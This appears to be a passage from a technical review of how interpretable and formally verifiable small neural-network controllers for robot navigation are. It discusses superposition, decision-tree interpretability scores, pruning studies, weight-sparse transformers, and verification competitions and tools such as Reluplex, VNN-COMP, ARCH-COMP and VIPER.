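This unit has mixed selectivity. An activity of 1.0 could mean that the robot is at the far end with half its charge, or halfway along with most of its charge. A second unit with different weights, u₂ = 0.8x − 0.6b, separates the two cases:

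| Position x | Battery b | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.0 | −0.125 |

A decoder would recover both position and battery level perfectly from the two units together, since x = 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ and b = 0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂. But an activity map of either unit would look blurred, because the battery level differs between visits to the same position. Silencing u₁ in the first case would change the decoded position from 1 to 0.4 and the decoded battery level from 0.5 to −0.3, so it would be hard to tell which change caused the robot's response.

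Training may not discourage this mixing, because a motor unit can get the position from the two mixed units as easily as from a single unit devoted to it. Floreano and Mondada's v_h4 has a double role, which shows that sharing can occur even among five units.

This example has as many units as quantities, but in superposition a network stores more quantities than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied this in very small networks that had to compress a list of features through a few hidden units and then reconstruct it. The networks kept only the most important features when features were active most of the time, but stored more features than they had hidden units when each feature was rarely active. For example, a network with two hidden units could store five features by giving each its own direction, 72° from the next.

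The same arrangement could store five landmarks, A to E, in two units. Landmark A sets the units to (1, 0), B sets them to (0.31, 0.95), and the others follow at equal steps around the circle. To check for a landmark, the network measures how far the activity extends in that landmark's direction, subtracts 0.31 and replaces negative results with zero. When only A is in view, the network correctly gives 0.69 for A and zero for the other four.

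If A and C are in view together, their activities sum. The result is zero for both A and C but 0.31 for B, which is not in view, so the code works only if landmarks rarely appear together.

Position and heading are always present, so a controller can't pack them together this way. Two units with linear readouts can hold only two independent quantities that are always present. Ease of interpretation therefore depends on the number of units relative to the number of quantities the task requires. Ten units may be easy to understand in a robot that follows a lamp but very hard to understand in one that also avoids predators and remembers where it found food.

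### A decision tree for every unit

To measure how much units share, researchers need to list the situations in which each one is active. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) did this with decision trees in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the car less than 0.2 m from the lane centre?", and makes a prediction at the end of each branch. They recorded trained controllers and fitted one tree per unit to predict that unit's activity from the robot's true state. Each branch describes a situation in which the unit responds in a particular way.

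Each branch of a tree could have at most three questions. In one controller that had learned to balance a pendulum, one unit's tree had a single question, whether the clockwise speed was above 0.33, so the unit mostly tracked the direction of rotation. Other units had trees with six branches.

Their most useful measure is the mutual information gap. For each situation, they calculated how much each unit's activity reveals about whether the robot is in it. They then subtracted the second-best unit's score from the best unit's and divided the difference by the uncertainty about the situation. Suppose a situation occurs half the time, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best unit provides 0.7 bits and the next best 0.3, the gap is 0.4. If both provide 0.7, the gap is zero, because no single unit stands out. The full formula also corrects for overlap between situations, such as moving forward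 slowly and moving forward quickly.

The researchers compared six kinds of network on three simulated tasks: balancing the pendulum, making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run, and keeping a car in its lane using camera images. A larger gap is better, and fewer branches make a shorter explanation:

| Network | Gap, pendulum | Gap, running | Gap, lane following | Branches per unit, lane following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
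| NCP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 4.12 |
| LSTM | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 4.25 |
| GRU | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 3.88 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 5.25 |
| CfC | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 5.50 |
| Fully connected | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 4.88 |

The NCP had the largest gap on all three tasks. Its lead was clearest by far in lane following, at 0.39 against 0.20 for the LSTM. On the other two tasks, the researchers trained each network five times, and the NCP's lead over the next best network was about as large as the spread between runs. They reported no spread for lane following, so a different set of trained networks might have given a smaller difference.

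One unit in the driving NCP responded to the car's offset from the lane centre and its heading error, the angle between the car and the lane. The unit's decision tree used thresholds of 0.2 m and 0.1 radians (about 6°), and it distinguished more situations when the car was to the right of the centre than when it was to the left. The tree makes this spatial signal readable, but it can't show whether the network remembered anything. The camera shows where the lane is, so the unit could have been responding only to the current image.

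Wang and colleagues also removed the driving NCP's eight command neurons one at a time and measured how far the car travelled without crashing, as a share of the full distance:

| Neuron removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share completed | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The researchers had suspected from the trees that some neurons mattered little. Neurons 3 and 4 mostly tracked the car's speed, and neuron 7 had no usable tree. Removing these three did little or no harm. There are 56 ways to pick three neurons out of eight, so if the researchers chose these before the test, the trees had predictive value. The removal test is better evidence than a plot of activity along a road, but it shows only which neurons the car needed, not that each needed neuron did what its tree described. Removing a neuron could also have done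 harm by depriving the motor neurons of a constant input.

### What the tree scores measure

Wang and colleagues deliberately gave all the networks similar numbers of cells, so their study compares architectures and doesn't test whether smaller networks are easier to understand. The layers they examined had four units for the pendulum, ten for running and eight for driving, although an LSTM keeps two values per unit. Hasani and Rus, who helped develop NCPs, are among the study's five authors.

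This evidence may bear more on the number of connections than on the number of units. The driving NCP had six synapses among its eight command neurons, where full connection would give 64. With so few links, a signal in one command neuron has limited ways to spread to the others, which could keep their roles separate. The CfC approximates the same liquid equation but apparently lacked the sparse wiring in this study, and its gap in lane following was only 0.14. This is only a hint that the wiring matters more than the equation, because the two networks also differed in other ways.

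Most of the evidence for easier explanations comes from the length of the trees rather than from tests with people. The researchers relied on earlier findings that people answer faster and feel more satisfied when explanations are shorter and introduce fewer new concepts. By that standard, the GRU did better than the NCP in lane following, with fewer branches per unit and slightly fewer questions per branch.

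A short tree can also mean that the method failed to explain a unit. If the unit responds to something missing from the researchers' list of states, its tree may never split and so explain nothing, as with neuron 7. A separate accuracy test reduces this worry somewhat. The researchers inferred the robot's situation from a unit's activity alone and checked what share of the inferred conditions were true. The NCP scored highest on the pendulum and running tasks, with 47% and 59%, but in lane following the GRU scored 62% and the NCP 60%. Even for the best networks, many of the inferred conditions were wrong.

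The rankings also depend somewhat on how the researchers grew the trees. When they repeated the pendulum analysis with stricter and looser settings, the NCP usually still had the largest gap. But when each branch had to cover at least a fifth of the recordings, the fully connected network scored 0.38 and the NCP 0.34.

Networks with larger gaps tended to have shorter explanations, which the researchers treat as support for the measure. But they calculated the gaps and the explanation lengths from the same trees, so some agreement was likely anyway. The correlation for lane following is also based on only six networks.

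Wang and colleagues ran what they call a minimal experiment with ten people. Participants saw the view from the car and the conditions that the trees had extracted, then predicted which of two steering angles the controller would choose. They were right 65% of the time for the NCP and 60% for the other networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped, since random guessing would give 50%. However, a person can often tell which way a car should steer by looking at the road. Without a group that saw only the images, the result doesn't show that the explanations added anything.

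### Removing connections and removing units

A 2025 study by Simmons-Edler and colleagues varied the number of both units and connections. Their agents move through ForageWorld, a simulated 96-by-96 grid with food, lakes and predators. An agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it. It earns reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half, so it has to leave places where food has run out and find its way back later.

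The standard agent had 512 gated recurrent units and about 6.5 million trainable parameters in total. The researchers pruned some agents towards 90% connection sparsity by removing the weights closest to zero. They started partway through training, when the agents already performed reasonably well. The pruned agents did about as well as the unpruned ones, but the other pruning methods the researchers tried severely reduced performance.

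Removing units hurt performance much more. An agent with 64 recurrent units performed far worse than the standard one, and a 128-unit agent did worse when pruned. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that a network needs high capacity to tolerate sparsity.

The total number of weights doesn't seem to explain the difference. The 64-unit agent had 550,000 parameters, and the 512-unit agent kept about 650,000 weights if pruning reached its target throughout. Each unit in the larger agent would then receive about 51 connections from recurrent units for each of the GRU's three sets of weights, compared with 64 in the small agent if it was fully connected. So for a similar number of weights, many sparsely connected units worked better than a few densely connected ones.

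This study provides the most direct evidence on small size in a spatial controller, but it doesn't show whether the small agent's individual units were easier or harder to understand. A small network is easier to inspect up to a point, but one that is too small for its task will do the task badly. Someone could perhaps describe all 64 units without learning how a competent forager finds its way. Having few units therefore helps when the task needs only a few quantities, as with a compass or a home vector, and becomes a handicap when the task needs more.

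Pruning also moderately improved the decoding of position from the hidden state. Linear decoders could recover an agent's position relative to its starting point at times up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. The researchers suggest that sparse networks store spatial information more compactly and modularly.

However, training also penalised errors in an additional output that reported the agent's position relative to the start. That output read the same hidden state as the decoders, so training directly encouraged the network to make position easy to read. When the researchers removed this auxiliary loss, decoding fell to chance. The pruning result shows that a sparse network can learn a position signal slightly better than a dense one when it is trained to report position, but not that sparsity leads a controller to store position without this training.

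The agents may well have needed the signal. Without the auxiliary loss, they performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones, which would make sense if long trips require a record of position. But the extra training could also have helped in some other way, so editing the stored position during a trip would be a more direct test.

Better decoding also doesn't guarantee an explanation that a person can follow. At 90% sparsity, the 512 units would still have about 79,000 recurrent weights, down from 786,000 in the dense version. The hidden layer of Floreano and Mondada's robot had at most 25 recurrent weights.

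### How many units carry the position signal

If pruning concentrates the position signal in a few units, a person might need to study only those. In the master's thesis *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, Berg (2025), a ForageWorld co-author, looked for such a group in agents that used 512 LSTM units instead of the GRU.

He measured each unit's contribution to a linear position decoder as

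contribution = |decoder weight| × standard deviation of the unit's activity

Multiplying a unit's weight by the standard deviation of its activity avoids mistaking a large weight for a large influence. A unit with a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 contributes 1, while a unit with a weight of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes only 0.1.

The decoder did nearly as well with only the 50 highest-contributing units as with all 512, but no better than chance with the 50 lowest-contributing units. In the pruned agent trained to report its position, a few units contributed more than in the dense agents.

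Berg calls this a lesion analysis, but he removed units only from the decoder. The agent still had all 512, so the test doesn't show that it relied on the top 50. The bottom 50 are also a poor comparison. He notes that some units stay inactive for whole episodes, and such units have a contribution of zero, so they carry no information about position. Fifty units picked at random from the active ones would be a better control. If they did almost as well as the top 50, the signal would be spread across many units.

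The thesis and the paper also differ on how pruning organises the signal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that in sparse networks, the units that helped to decode past positions were more distinct from those that helped to decode future positions. Berg reports that the same units contributed to both in the sparse network, and that this overlap was less evident in the dense one. The two studies used different recurrent units, which may explain the disagreement, but both conclusions come mainly from comparing plots of decoder weights. Pruning may concentrate the position signal, but it isn't yet clear that it divides the units into groups with separate functions.

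Another experiment in the thesis shows that a part's wiring can be a misleading guide to what it does. Berg added ready-made attractor networks to some agents. Each contained a bump of activity that could keep track of position by moving across a sheet of units. Training determined how the bump moved. In one version, the signal that moved the bump became stuck near its maximum, so the bump travelled at a constant speed in a fixed direction whatever the agent did. Someone looking only at the connections might have concluded that the circuit stored position, but it could have given the agent little information beyond how long the episode had lasted.

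### Sparse connections in language models

Some of the most detailed work on sparse connections comes from language models and does not concern space. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, to predict the next piece of Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

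The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when the activity of everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average. At the same level of accuracy, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense models' circuits.

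The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them, so a person could almost trace the circuit without first knowing the task.

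Another circuit counts how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding code. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a wrong answer. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A successful prediction about new inputs is much stronger evidence of understanding than a short description. But this circuit was harder to isolate than the first one because its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

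When the researchers widened a model but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and easier to interpret, as measured by circuit size. Each unit in the wider model has fewer connections, so it is less likely to serve several functions. Making a model sparser without widening it also produced smaller circuits, but made the model less capable. These results are consistent with those from ForageWorld, where the large network tolerated pruning better than the smaller ones.

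Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This increase might be practical for a network of a few hundred units, which needs little computing power to begin with, although the ratio may be different for a recurrent controller.

Even with sparse connections, concepts in more complex tasks were still spread over several units that also had other functions. The researchers explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose those tasks because they looked simple. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can also be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. This is reasonable for tracing a circuit, but it means the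 overall share of explained weights partly reflects how many weights are zero.

The case for few connections is therefore stronger than the case for few units. In language models, sparse training produced much smaller circuits that researchers could test. The evidence for spatial controllers is weaker. Decoding improved moderately after pruning, and NCPs had better tree scores, but they differ from the networks they were compared with in more than their wiring. No one seems to have traced a complete position circuit in a pruned controller, from the sensors through the stored position to the motors.

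### Few units active at once

In a narrow network, sparse activity makes units harder to interpret, because rare features are easier to store in superposition. In the landmark example, two units could store five landmarks because the landmarks rarely appeared together.

In a wide layer, limiting the number of active units can instead help to separate one memory from another. Misiek and colleagues' robot has 20,000 Kenyon cells, of which 200 are active for each view. If two views activated random sets of cells, they would share only about two (200 × 200/20,000), and silencing all the cells for one view would hardly affect the robot's memory of the other. If each view activated a random half of the cells, two views would share about 5,000, and silencing one view's cells would badly damage the memory of the other. Similar views overlap more than random ones, so the real separation is weaker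 than this, but the principle holds. However, sparse activity doesn't shorten the full list of cells that an observer has to examine.

Sparse connections may encourage sparse activity. As Gao and colleagues removed more weights, signals inside their models became more concentrated in a few channels. They also found that with sparse weights, more units could be active at once before their meanings began to merge. Someone comparing two controllers therefore has to vary connection sparsity and activity sparsity separately, or they may mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

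There is little direct evidence from spatial controllers. Lin and colleagues' agent benefited from sparse input with only one type of memory, and that result concerns performance, not interpretability. The NCP and ForageWorld comparisons weren't designed to vary activity sparsity. It would be useful for researchers to train the same controller several times with the same units and connections but different limits on how many units can be active. They could then silence the units most active near one landmark and check whether the agent loses track of only that landmark or several others too.

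## What can be formally verified about a small controller

Someone who can't explain what each unit in a controller does may still be able to prove how the controller will behave. A verification program takes the network's weights, a set of possible inputs and a claim. It proves the claim for every input in the set, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, so it can rule out rare failures that a test drive would probably miss.

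### A correct command and a safe journey

The simplest claims, called open-loop claims, concern a single output of the network, for example that a car pointing too far left always gets a command to steer right. A closed-loop claim is about what the vehicle does over time, such as staying in its lane for the next ten seconds. Proving it also requires a model of the vehicle, because each command changes what the sensors measure next.

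In this example, a car should point straight along a road. Its heading error e is in radians and is positive when the car points too far left. The controller has two rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its total input if that is positive, and zero otherwise:

h1 = max(0, e)

h2 = max(0, −e)

u = −2h1 + 2h2

A negative steering command u turns the car right. After each step, the heading error is

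next e = e + 0.1u

When e is between 0.1 and 0.2, h1 is in the same range, h2 is zero, and u is between −0.4 and −0.2. These bounds prove the open-loop claim that the car steers right, but not that it straightens out. If the car responded 12 times as strongly, so that the coefficient on u rose from 0.1 to 1.2, the next error would be e − 2.4e = −1.4e. The car would swing from side to side, further each time, even though every command was in the correct direction.

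### Bounding the next heading error

Suppose e starts anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The quickest way to bound the next error is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 0.2, so u lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the next error lies between −0.24 and 0.24. This range is wider than the starting one, so it looks as though the error could grow.

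The calculation is too pessimistic because it does not account for how the quantities are related. It includes cases where the car points 0.2 to the left while steering as hard as possible to the left, which never happens with this controller.

Case-splitting tightens the bound by considering each ReLU's active and silent states separately. If e is positive, h1 = e and h2 = 0, so u = −2e. If e is negative, h1 = 0 and h2 = −e, so u is again −2e. In both cases, the next error is e − 0.2e = 0.8e, so the error shrinks to at most 0.16. This result depends on keeping the relation u = −2e, because splitting and then using plain intervals gives a bound of 0.2, which shows no shrinking.

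Linear bound propagation keeps part of the relation without splitting. For e between −0.2 and 0.2, h1 lies between the lines 0.5e and 0.5e + 0.1, and h2 between −0.5e and −0.5e + 0.1. Combining these puts u between −2e − 0.2 and −2e + 0.2. The next error is between 0.8e − 0.02 and 0.8e + 0.02, so it is at most 0.18. This bound is looser than the exact answer but tight enough to prove that the error shrinks.

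The differences add up when each step starts from the bound that the previous step produced:

| Method | Largest error after 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.24 | 1.24 |
| Splitting, then plain intervals | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Linear bounds without splitting | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Splitting with the exact relation | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The reachable set contains all the states that the controlled vehicle can enter from a given set of starting states. After ten steps, the true reachable set here runs from about −0.02 to 0.02. Verification programs usually compute a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. With plain intervals, the larger set would include states in which this car points 71° off the road after ten steps. If the larger set stays clear of an obstacle, the vehicle is safe. If it touches the obstacle, the result is inconclusive, because the vehicle may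 be unable to enter the overlapping states.

### Why exact verification can be hard

A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ possible patterns of active and silent units, which is 524,288 for 19 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. A program could check every pattern separately for 19 units but could never finish for 300.

These numbers are upper bounds, and many patterns can't occur. In the steering example, h1 and h2 are never active together, because e can't be both positive and negative. Having few inputs also limits the patterns. A single layer of 19 ReLUs with five inputs can produce at most 16,664 patterns, about 3% of the total. A verifier can also discard many patterns when its bounds show that a unit stays active or stays inactive for every input in the set.

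Even so, no known method is fast for every ReLU network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the exact problem is NP-complete by turning a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network's inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. If q1, q2 and q3 are the three parts of a condition, one ReLU checks it:

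y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

The value of y is 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network's output is the sum of the y values, so with 20 conditions it can reach 20 only if some choice satisfies them all. Additional ReLUs rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output can reach the number of conditions could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Nobody knows how to do that, and most computer scientists believe it is impossible.

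NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing programs solved all of them.

The figure of 524,288 doesn't apply to the 19-neuron NCP that steered a car, because its neurons aren't ReLUs. They respond through smooth sigmoid curves, so they have no separate on and off states to count. A verifier has to enclose each curve between simpler bounds and follow the network's activity over time. The NCP's small size limits the number of curves, but a pattern count can't indicate how hard the proof would be.

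### Aircraft advice

The best-known test networks in this field come from an early version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Its 45 networks replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which give the distance to the other aircraft, two angles measured from the drone's heading, and the two speeds. The five outputs score the possible advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

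Katz and colleagues' 2017 program, Reluplex, avoided most splits by tightening the bounds on each unit as it searched. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. In one test, Reluplex proved for 41 networks that the score for "no turn needed" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This took about 110 hours of computing, and the program ran out of time on the other four networks. It also found a fault in one network, an input for which the advice disagreed with the lookup table.

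By 2026, this had become an easy test. VNN-COMP gave each program 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and claim. Three programs solved all 186, proving 139 claims and finding counterexamples to the other 47. They ran on graphics processors, so better hardware accounts for some of the progress, but the methods have also improved. Ladner and colleagues report that the best programs combine linear bounds with splitting.

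All of these results are open-loop, meaning they show what advice a network gives but not whether an aircraft that follows it stays clear of others. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers a competition for closed-loop proofs that includes a related system, VerticalCAS. Its nine networks have 100 hidden units each and advise a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. A second aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds.

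Whether the networks passed depended on how the pilot responded and how fast the aircraft was descending at the start, which an open-loop proof would not reveal. If the pilot always chose the middle of the accelerations that the advice allowed, the programs proved the claim for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second but found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest together, the claim held only at 19.5. The proofs don't cover a pilot who switches between these two ways of responding. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting when a violation occurs, so a violation is not a collision.

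### Sparse weights and stable units

A ReLU is stable if it is always active, or always silent, for every input in the set being checked. The verifier doesn't need to split a stable unit. In the steering example both units are unstable, because e can have either sign. But another network could steer in exactly the same way with one stable unit:

h3 = max(0, e + 1)

u = −2h3 + 2

For e between −0.2 and 0.2, h3 is always e + 1, so u is again −2e and there is only one case to check.

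Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, tested whether training could make networks easier to verify. Their networks recognised handwritten digits. For each image, a verifier tried to prove that no change of up to 0.1 in the pixels' brightness would alter the answer:

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Images with a proof | Average time per image |
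|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered images | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 s |
| Adding a penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82% | 22 s |
| Also removing small weights | 98.99% | 89% | 12 s |

The verifier had up to an hour per image for the network in the top row and only two minutes for the others. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to sparsity, since absent connections leave fewer variables in the equations the verifier solves. But most of the gain came from the penalty, which also makes the remaining weights smaller. Smaller weights narrow the range of each unit's input and can make more units stable, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from absent connections alone. A separate penalty on unstable units sped up the proofs by another factor of 4 to 13.

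Relusplitter, a more recent test used in VNN-COMP 2026, rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more unstable units, which makes the same claim harder to prove. Sparse connections and stable units should therefore make a small controller easier to verify, although both studies used mainly image classifiers and other feedforward networks rather than navigating agents.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One VNN-COMP test combined a controller for a simulated quadrotor, a learned model of its flight and a stability measure in a network of only 275 parameters. Two programs solved all 80 problems, but no other program proved any claims. By contrast, one program proved all 18 claims about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the programs had an average of 27 seconds per quadrotor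 problem and 20 minutes per image problem. Some of the image claims also allowed changes to only one pixel, while the quadrotor claims covered whole regions of flight.

### Proving that a robot reaches its goal

The quadrotor claims are hard to verify because they are about stability over unlimited time. To prove stability, researchers look for a Lyapunov function, a number that falls at every step. In the steering example, the size of the heading error falls by 20% per step for every starting error, so a proof about one step covers all later steps. A larger system may have no obvious Lyapunov function, so the designers train a second network to calculate one. The verifier then has to check both networks together with the vehicle's movements.

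The alternative is to compute the reachable set for a limited time. In one of the ARCH-COMP tasks, a simulated robot starts near (3, 3) and must be in a goal area around the origin after six seconds, without entering a square obstacle. The controller has two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs and chooses a new command every 0.2 seconds, so the verifier has to propagate the reachable set through the network 30 times.

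Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers of this size. One had standard reinforcement learning. The other had robust training, which adjusts the weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single points. Three of the verification programs gave these results:

| Program | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved in 135 s | Proved in 22 s |
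| JuliaReach | Not proved | Proved in 7.6 s |

CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting positions into 640 pieces for the standard controller but only 25 for the robust one. The two networks have the same number of units, so training made the difference. It would take several networks of each kind to show how reliably robust training helps.

Other ARCH-COMP results also show that unit count matters less than one might expect. Three programs proved that a controller with 500 hidden units in one layer brings a simulated car to its target, in about 7 to 11 seconds each. A quadrotor controller with only 192 hidden units took CORA 33 seconds to verify and CROWN-Reach almost an hour, and JuliaReach couldn't verify it. JuliaReach succeeded in about ten seconds after its developers narrowed the range of starting positions and speeds by a factor of 100. The number of decisions also matters, because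 small errors in the bounds can build up at each one. Balancing a pole on a cart for ten seconds takes 500 decisions, and CORA could verify the controller only with the starting ranges cut to 40% of their intended width.

A closed-loop proof also depends on the model of the vehicle. Three programs proved that a pendulum controller reaches its target range in time if it updates every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as updating continuously and found a run in which the pendulum reached the range too late. A correct proof may therefore not hold for a real robot whose timing, friction or sensor noise differs from the model's.

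Verification programs can also have errors. The VNN-COMP organisers penalised the winning program once and NeuralSAT 94 times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Rounding can turn a very narrow success into a failure. Ladner and colleagues hope that future programs will have to produce proofs that other software can check.

### Controllers with memory

All the controllers in the ARCH-COMP tests are feedforward networks with fewer than a thousand units. A recurrent controller is harder to verify because its next command depends on its hidden state as well as its sensors. The reachable set must therefore include combinations of position, heading and hidden state. If the 19 units were recurrent ReLUs, unrolling them over 50 steps would give 950 ReLUs, each of which could be active or silent.

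For a very small network, a short calculation can prove a claim about the closed loop without following every step. The corridor robot described earlier has one unit, with the rule h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) away from the walls, and moves 10h centimetres east at each step. If h is between 0.5 and 1, the next value lies between tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 and tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, which is inside the same range. The hidden state therefore stays in this range, and keeps the robot moving east, until the robot touches a wall. The robot moves at least 5 cm per step, so in a corridor 4 m long it reaches the east wall within 80 steps.

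Liquid networks allow a similar but weaker proof. Hasani's update rule for NCPs is a weighted average, so if the weights are positive and all the averaged values lie between −1 and 1, a unit's activity stays in that range for any camera input. Hasani and colleagues describe their continuous-time networks as stable and bounded. *Liquid-Graph Time-Constant Network for Multi-Agent Systems Control* (2024) proves that the hidden state of a related controller for groups of robots stays between −1 and 1, under certain conditions on its weights. Such a proof can guarantee that a steering command never exceeds its limit, but a car can leave the road without exceeding that limit. Proving that the car is safe requires a model of the car and the road.

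Continuous-time networks raise another difficulty, because their activity follows a differential equation between sensor readings. A verifier must enclose every possible solution, and the enclosure tends to grow over time. GoTube, which several of the NCP developers helped create, uses statistics instead. It simulates many runs from the edge of the starting set, estimates how far other runs could stray from them, and builds a tube around them all. The user might ask for 99% confidence that the tube contains every possible run. That is much stronger than showing that 99% of runs are safe, but weaker than a proof, because there is a small chance that the tube is too narrow.

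The closed-form networks (CfCs) that flew drones to a chair could remove part of the difficulty because, as *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) notes, they need no step-by-step solution. A verifier could apply its bounds directly to their formula. But the drone's movement would still follow a differential equation, and the reachable set would still have to include the hidden state.

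### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to verify. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural controller. The tree then chooses the actions in place of the network, whereas Wang and colleagues fitted trees to single units to explain them.

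*MAVIPER* (2022) explains the VIPER procedure. The current tree controls the agent, and VIPER records the states it visits. The original network then labels each state with the action it would have taken. VIPER gives more weight to states where a bad action would be especially harmful and fits a new tree to all the data collected so far. After several rounds, it keeps the best tree. Letting the tree control the agent matters because its mistakes lead to states the network would rarely visit, and the tree has to learn what to do there.

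A tree for the steering example might have three rules. If e is above 0.05, set u to −0.4; if e is below −0.05, set u to 0.4; otherwise, set u to 0. Outside the middle range, the error shrinks by 0.04 per step. An error of 0.2 therefore falls to 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, and then stays at 0.04. Checking the three rules proves that the car is always within 0.05 of straight after at most four steps.

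The proof applies only if the tree steers the car. If the original network keeps control, it may act differently from the tree in the states that matter. The tree may also perform worse than the network, or need so many branches that it is no longer simple. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through a very deep tree by hand, and that VIPER handles only a fixed list of actions, not continuous steering. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't always achieve the best performance for their size.

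Memory also makes navigation controllers harder to verify. A tree that receives only the current sensor readings can't imitate a robot that responds differently to two identical stretches of wall. It would need the hidden state as an input, and then a proof about the robot's behaviour would also have to cover the network that updates the hidden state.

### When the controller sees through a camera

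A small controller may be only a small part of the system that needs verifying. In the NCP driving system, for example, the camera layers hold nearly all the parameters. A proof about the NCP alone could assume a range for each of its 32 input features, but it wouldn't show that the camera layers' outputs stay within those ranges on a real road.

The set of possible images is also hard to define, because no simple formula gives every image a camera might record from a certain position in any weather. One VNN-COMP test avoids this problem because it includes only tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Movements that small are useful for testing verification programs but don't cover a robot crossing a room.

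In another test, a network that generates images replaces the camera of a controller that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and the controller steers from the resulting image. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs. Nine programs solved all 60 problems, which involved checking whether the steering stays close to that of a simple linear controller. This suggests that the camera layers don't necessarily prevent verification if the images depend on only a few numbers. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include puddles or a low sun.

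### Proofs about what a network represents

A proof about behaviour doesn't establish what any unit represents. The two steering networks above behave identically for errors up to 0.2, so any proof about one network's behaviour in that range also holds for the other. But one network has separate units for errors to the left and to the right, while the other has a single unit that responds to both. On a larger scale, Relusplitter changes a network's units without changing its outputs.

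Claims about internal variables can still be verified if they are stated precisely. Two examples are the calculation for the corridor robot and Noorman and colleagues' proof that a designed ring can hold any heading. For a trained network, a researcher could attach a linear decoder as an extra output and use the verifier to try to prove that the decoded position is always within 10 cm of the true one. The proof would have to cover every hidden state that the robot could have at each position, including those produced by unusual routes. Such a proof would be a much stronger result than a small average error in recordings.

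One VNN-COMP test comes close to this, although it uses an ordinary output instead of a decoder. A network generates a picture of a car at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The best programs proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Distance is a spatial quantity, but the second network was trained to output it, so the result doesn't show that a controller would store distance without being trained to.

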